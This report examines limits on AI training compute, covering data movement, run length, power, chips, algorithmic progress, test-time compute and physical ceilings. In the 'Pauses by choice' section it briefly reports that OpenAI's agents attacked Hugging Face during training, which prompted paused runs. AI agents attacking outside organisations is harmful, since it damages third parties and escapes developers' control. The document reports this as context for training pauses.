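The useful batch size grows as a model improves, but nobody knows how quickly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run a million times larger could use batches ten times larger. Researchers at DeepSeek found growth closer to the cube root, which would allow batches about 100 times larger. The threshold for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP with the DeepSeek figure. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends.

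Shallower models would help too, because layers have to run in order. Halving the number of layers and making each one wider would quadruple the largest possible run. The researchers found little good evidence on how much this would reduce performance, so they inferred the usual number of layers from the models in the Chinchilla experiments.

These constraints don't affect every domain equally. Cai and colleagues estimate that, for the same total compute, mathematics benefits more from training a smaller model on more text, while common sense benefits more from a larger model. A smaller model has less work to divide among chips at each step, and training it on more text takes more steps, which must run in order. If these estimates hold for much larger models, developers will find it harder to spread a run across many chips when mathematics is the priority.

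If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach the 10²⁸ FLOP threshold in about May 2027. The largest known run is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. At that growth rate, the remaining 20-fold increase takes ln 20 / ln 5 ≈ 1.9 years. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, projects slower growth, from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028.

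The largest known training run has grown more slowly than fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies growth of about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. At that rate, the 10²⁸ FLOP run would come in the autumn of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, even estimates labelled "confident" may be off by a factor of three, or about eight months of growth at fivefold a year.

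### Why developers don't simply train for longer

A longer run needs fewer chips for the same compute, and it raises both data-movement limits. In the five-step calculation, a nine-month run can process three times as many tokens, which allows three times as many parameters, so its limit is nine times higher. The compute at which utilization starts to fall also rises about nine times, from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

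But chips and algorithms keep improving, and a developer who starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* (2022) turns this into a formula. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date T and starts at time S. If the value of each month of training grows at a continuous rate g with the starting date, the run produces

(T − S) × e^(gS).

Starting later reduces the first factor, the length of the run (T − S), and increases the second. Their product is largest when the run lasts 1/g.

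In its latest estimate, Epoch AI assumes that every year algorithms get three times as efficient and hardware provides 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Together, these make training 4.05 times as effective each year, so g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4, and the best length for a run is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. The table compares runs that all end two years from now on the same budget.

| Length of run | Start | Value of each month of training | Total |
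|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Now | 1.0 | 24 |
| 12 months | In 12 months | 4.05 | 49 |
| 8.6 months | In 15.4 months | 6.0 | 52 |
| 3 months | In 21 months | 11.6 | 35 |

The developer who starts now finishes with less than half as much compute as the one who waits more than a year. But a 12-month run is nearly as good as one of the best length, so the calculation is a much stronger argument against two-year runs than against one-year runs. The result depends on uncertain trends, and Epoch's 90% interval for the best length is 6 to 14 months.

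The maximum length of a training run depends heavily on what the developer can upgrade. The 2022 version of *The Longest Training Run* put it at 3.55 years if only hardware improved. If algorithms also improved and budgets grew, the maximum was 1.2 years for developers who can replace their hardware during a run and 3 months for those who can't. Epoch now leaves growing budgets out of the calculation because it believes developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

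Developers also have products to release. A defender of the theory concedes, in a reply to *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, which tests the theory against actual runs, that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying a release. He still expects runs to stay under about a year. A long run also commits a developer to one method. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers need experiments to confirm they have the right algorithm before they spend so much on a single run.

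Frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects them to reach the best length in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and all else stayed the same, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

### What Epoch AI projected for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030, assuming a run lasts two to nine months. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible.

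| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips for one run | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

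Epoch expected power to run short first, followed by chips. It started from Llama 3.1, whose training run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times as much power (5,000 divided by 4 × 2 × 3), or close to 6 gigawatts. All American data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

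A developer that can't get enough power at one site could spread a run over several. Epoch AI thought that the links between data centres could support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP or more, so finding enough power would be harder than moving the data.

### What has happened since

Training compute has grown faster than the projection required. Fourfold growth from Llama 3.1 would have brought training runs to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025, but Grok 4 used about three times as much.

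Data centres have grown quickly too. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and that the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. At 8 bits and 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could do about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days if its owner used the whole site for one run. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, could do 2.3 × 10²⁸. Sites that could pass the data-movement threshold for H100s are therefore already under construction.

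A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of about 10.6 million H100s for nine months, seven times the capacity of Colossus 2. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, a large enough site would open in the summer of 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site in January 2028, growth will have slowed to a doubling about every 11 months, and a large enough site would open around the middle of 2029. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so developers would have to start construction by the end of 2027 to have the site by 2030.

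Chip production seems less likely to stop a single run of this size. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, but training compute is growing twice as fast, and longer runs explain only part of the difference. If runs stayed the same length, the largest run's share of the world's new chips would have to double every year. In 2024 the main bottlenecks in chip production were memory and packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor.

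Developers also need chips for work other than training. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of the power that goes to AI. By May 2026, users' demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so developers give up revenue when they use chips for training instead of serving customers. Chips could shift between companies, since OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

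Building a site costs much more than using it for one training run. At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour for an H100, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $12 billion and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about $240 billion. If rental prices fell as fast as chip performance per dollar has been improving, the larger run would cost about $33 billion five years later. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and a year of spending at that rate, about $40 billion, would just cover the larger run at the lower price.

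Most developers would run out of money well before latency stopped them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a 1.1-gigawatt data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. A 6-gigawatt site at the same price per gigawatt would cost about $190 billion, which investors would expect to earn back from many runs and many customers. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 prices.

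The supply of text is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text, that it would grow 50% by 2030, and that images, audio and video might triple the usable data. The Chinchilla rule implies that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 180 trillion tokens, and one of 2 × 10²⁹ needs about 820 trillion. Both are possible if most of the web is worth training on.

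Other forecasts are less optimistic. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts that the largest model of 2028 will have less than a quarter of the text it needs, and *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time. Developers can repeat text or have models write more, with uncertain returns. The supply of text also varies widely between domains. A run that needs hundreds of trillions of tokens will use up all the writing on Welsh law long before it runs out of web pages, so the additional text will mostly come from subjects that were already well covered.

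For the next few years, the tightest constraint is probably the supply of completed data centres with enough power, much as Epoch AI predicted. Data movement starts to limit three-month runs at about the same size, but developers can ease that limit with longer runs and better networks. Epoch's *AI in 2030* still considers it feasible for the trends to continue until 2030. It lists shortages of chips or energy, a change of mood among investors, and strict regulation among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

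### Pauses by choice

In 2026, developers also held back training they had the chips to run. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again stopped training its latest models until it had better safeguards.

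A 90-day run with a fixed deadline loses about 16% of its compute if it pauses for two weeks, which is small compared with fivefold annual growth. A pause can affect particular domains more. If a developer closes only its riskiest training environments, training stops on the skills taught there but can continue in other subjects.

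## Can better algorithms or longer thinking make up for limited hardware?

Better algorithms can make up for a good deal of missing hardware. Each year, developers need several times less training compute to reach the same level of capability. But they find and test better algorithms by running experiments, which also take hardware. Longer thinking can improve a model's answers without another training run, though it helps most in domains where right answers are easy to recognize.

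### Measuring progress in algorithms

Suppose a new training method needs only 10²⁵ FLOP to produce a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method. A developer who switches gets the same benefit as from three times as much hardware. *Effective compute* puts both kinds of gain on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

Researchers call the growth in efficiency *algorithmic progress*, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that much of it may come from better training data.

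The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute a model needs to reach it each year. If that minimum falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, efficiency has grown about 3.2-fold a year. But few models reach any given level with a known amount of compute. According to Epoch AI, some trend lines based on only a handful of models imply an absurd gain of 30,000-fold a year.

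Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used many more models. They took capability estimates from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, on its original scale, and related them to compute with

C = k ln F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the return to extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 from models that differed in size but not in training method. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from hardware alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

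That sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on k, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

If k is smaller, compute explains less of the progress and algorithms explain more. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. The same analysis suggests that with training compute fixed, algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

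### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| A small model with fixed data and size | 1.6-fold |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Scores on many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| All training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

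Gundlach derives the lowest figure in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* from the records of NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly. This estimate holds the data fixed, so it leaves out any gain from better data. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the threefold figure in a 2024 analysis. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it alongside a similar estimate based on the prices of open models and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

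The tenfold figure is Ho's best guess in the Epoch essay. He notes that at this rate, efficiency would have grown a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and that the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Better data could explain part of it. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

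MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates. It tracks the least compute used to reach each level of capability over time. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by 60-fold a year in a subjectively weighted average. Developers who are catching up can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, as was done with DistilBERT. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use, so these figures are a poor guide to how far it could get with fixed hardware.

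### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose two methods do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but as training compute F grows, the loss above the floor falls as F^(−0.10) with the old method and F^(−0.14) with the new one. To match the new method at F, the old one then needs (F/10¹⁵)^0.4 times as much compute. That is 2.5 times as much at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 16 times at 10¹⁸ and about 630 times at 10²².

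*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the compute saved by using transformers instead of LSTMs, an older kind of network, grew as the target loss fell. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Most of the smaller innovations that the researchers tested gave about the same saving at every scale, and less than tenfold in total.

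The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Switching to transformers accounted for 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and amount of text accounted for another 3.7-fold. Together, the two make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

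The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the exact multipliers are doubtful. But if the pattern holds, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs and would fade if those runs stopped growing.

### Does the efficiency carry over to other domains?

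Most of these estimates measure text prediction or benchmark scores, and progress elsewhere has moved at a different pace. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The paper also cites a survey by Katja Grace of fields including chess, Go and physics simulation, where algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Grace considered these figures optimistic, because people notice fields that progress quickly and are easy to measure.

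How widely a gain spreads across subjects probably depends on its source. A better network design can help with any text the network reads, while a cleaner set of mathematics problems mainly helps with mathematics and related subjects. If most algorithmic progress comes from better data, a sixfold gain on popular benchmarks could come with a much smaller gain in nursing or Welsh law.

### What happens if compute growth slows?

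Developers use much of their hardware to search for better algorithms. Epoch estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that experiments took most of the rest. Small experiments can't fully replace large ones, because an algorithm that helps only at scale looks unremarkable in a small test.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this dependence. Their two equations are

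Y = F(AC) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency gain and E is the compute for experiments. F is now a function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. This rate can stay constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If experiments stop growing, algorithmic progress gradually slows towards zero. When training and experimental compute grow together, the model gives

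growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1% of extra effective compute. The researchers estimate γ at 0.454 and quote a value of 0.95 for λ/β. With compute growing fivefold a year, the horizon would double about every six months. If compute grew only as fast as chip performance per dollar, at 49% a year, a doubling would take almost two years.

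To test the model, the researchers checked whether time horizons rise steadily with compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, but the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than otherwise. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer still.

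The model assumes that horizons have grown at a constant rate, but METR's later data shows them doubling much faster since 2024. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so better data or reasoning methods may weaken the link between compute and capabilities. The model also makes a more basic assumption that researchers' labour, human or artificial, never makes up for missing experiments.

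### Can AI researchers replace scarce compute?

AI systems could reduce the need for hardware by choosing experiments better, finding mistakes before a run starts and writing more efficient code. How much this helps depends on whether labour can substitute for experiments. If research output is proportional to labour^0.67 × compute^0.33, ten times as much labour produces 4.7 times as much research with the same hardware. If every idea instead needs a fixed amount of testing, extra labour adds nothing once the hardware is fully occupied. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour substitutes for experiments using data on companies' spending, but their results were inconclusive.

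Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI research assistance would keep accelerating progress without any growth in hardware or staff. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

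They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch's data that multiplying effective compute by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The available evidence suggests that each extra point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. With these values, tripling efficiency would lead to a further gain of 1.9-fold, then 1.4-fold, then 1.2-fold, and the effect would die out.

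That conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year instead of threefold, while research effort has still grown threefold, the threshold falls to about 9%. At tenfold it falls to about 7%, and the feedback would already sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and progress that depends on larger training runs wouldn't continue on fixed hardware.

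The feedback seems to be getting stronger. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But outsiders can check little of the evidence from inside companies. According to Globaia, METR assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic in October 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

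Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not reach every domain. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. The researchers expect an early acceleration to favour software, mathematics and games, where results can be checked quickly, while messier domains progress slowly.

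The acceleration could also stall within AI research, because Amdahl's law applies there too. If training has two necessary parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute cannot fall by more than half.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A developer can also use more compute when a model answers. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many separate attempts from which a person or program selects one. The model has to write a chain of reasoning in order, so its generation speed limits how long the chain can get in a given time, while separate attempts can run at the same time.

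Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 is right is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If a model gets a question right in 5% of its attempts, a perfect checker will almost always let it reach the right answer, after about 20 attempts on average. Without a checker, a user who picks an attempt at random is right only 5% of the time. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either if some wrong answer appears more often than the right one.

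An imperfect checker gives a result in between. Of 100 attempts, about 5 are right and 95 are wrong. If the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. The calculation also assumes that the model has the same 5% chance of solving every problem. If it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, 100 attempts are no better than one.

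In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on real programming problems, using automatic tests to check each attempt. One model solved 15.9% of the problems with a single attempt and 56% with 250. Where no automatic check existed and voting or reward models chose the answer, results stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Extra inference compute therefore helps more in many of the same domains as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

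### When more thinking makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details. A question might mention an apple and an orange, add a probability about their varieties, and ask how many fruits there are. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to use the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's models resisted such distractions better, but when a question only resembled a familiar problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution.

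In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Longer reasoning led some models to give less weight to study time, which was the best predictor, and more weight to plausible but weaker predictors. Worked examples largely corrected this. The tasks were designed to expose such failures, so they don't show how common the failures are in ordinary use. The models are also now old.

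Thinking also can't supply a fact a model never learned. Later in 2025, James Xu Zhao and colleagues tested reasoning models on questions that depend heavily on factual knowledge. More reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy, and it led some models to attempt questions they had previously declined, often with invented answers. A search tool may help more with these questions than further reasoning.

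### What the extra thinking costs

A model is trained once, but it uses inference compute for every answer. Suppose a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per attempt at a question. At 100 attempts per question, answering 100 million questions takes as much compute as the training run. That many attempts can be worthwhile for a mathematical proof or a drug candidate, but hardly for a routine email.

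Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token for equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the size of the drop varied by task. But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model writes. If the price per token falls tenfold and the model writes 30 times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much.

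Heavy use of inference can also take hardware away from other research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds AI assistance valuable, but chips running coding agents can't run training experiments at the same time.

### How much room is left?

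Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimated how far effective compute could eventually grow. They describe the work as a rough research note.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | About 13 |
| Chip technology | About 6 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | About 5 |
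| Total | About 24 |

The chip technology figure depends on engineers approaching Landauer's limit, and falls to about 2 for current kinds of chip. The production figure depends on AI's share of electricity growing 100-fold and solar power raising the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold.

The software estimate is the largest and the weakest. It starts from the claim that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, while a future model would need 10²⁹. If the two were equally capable, software would have at least five orders of magnitude left to gain. The researchers then add another 4 to 12, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. This second step contributes more than half of the 13 orders of magnitude and relies on a separate estimate that was still unpublished.

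The comparison with people is uncertain too. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith considered values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for matching the brain's abilities. Over 30 years, that is roughly 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, or three to seven orders of magnitude less than the 10²⁹ figure. That figure was also a projection, about 200 times the largest publicly known training run. The 30-year estimate also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brains people are born with.

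A more serious problem for breadth is that a person can specialize in only one or two fields in a lifetime, while a general model has to know law, chemistry, programming and hundreds of languages. A thousand specialists with separate lifetimes of learning would take 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than the largest known training run. That figure overstates the human total, because specialists learn many of the same things in childhood. But it suggests that people's advantage in learning efficiency is smaller when the goal is to cover every domain than when it is to master a single profession.

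Twenty-four orders of magnitude of effective compute also wouldn't help every domain equally. More compute can't predict a fair coin toss or win a solved game against perfect play. It can't replace records that nobody kept or make a six-week laboratory experiment finish sooner. Better software might learn more from each experiment or need fewer of them, but performance in a domain with slow feedback could still improve far more slowly than in mathematics on the same hardware.
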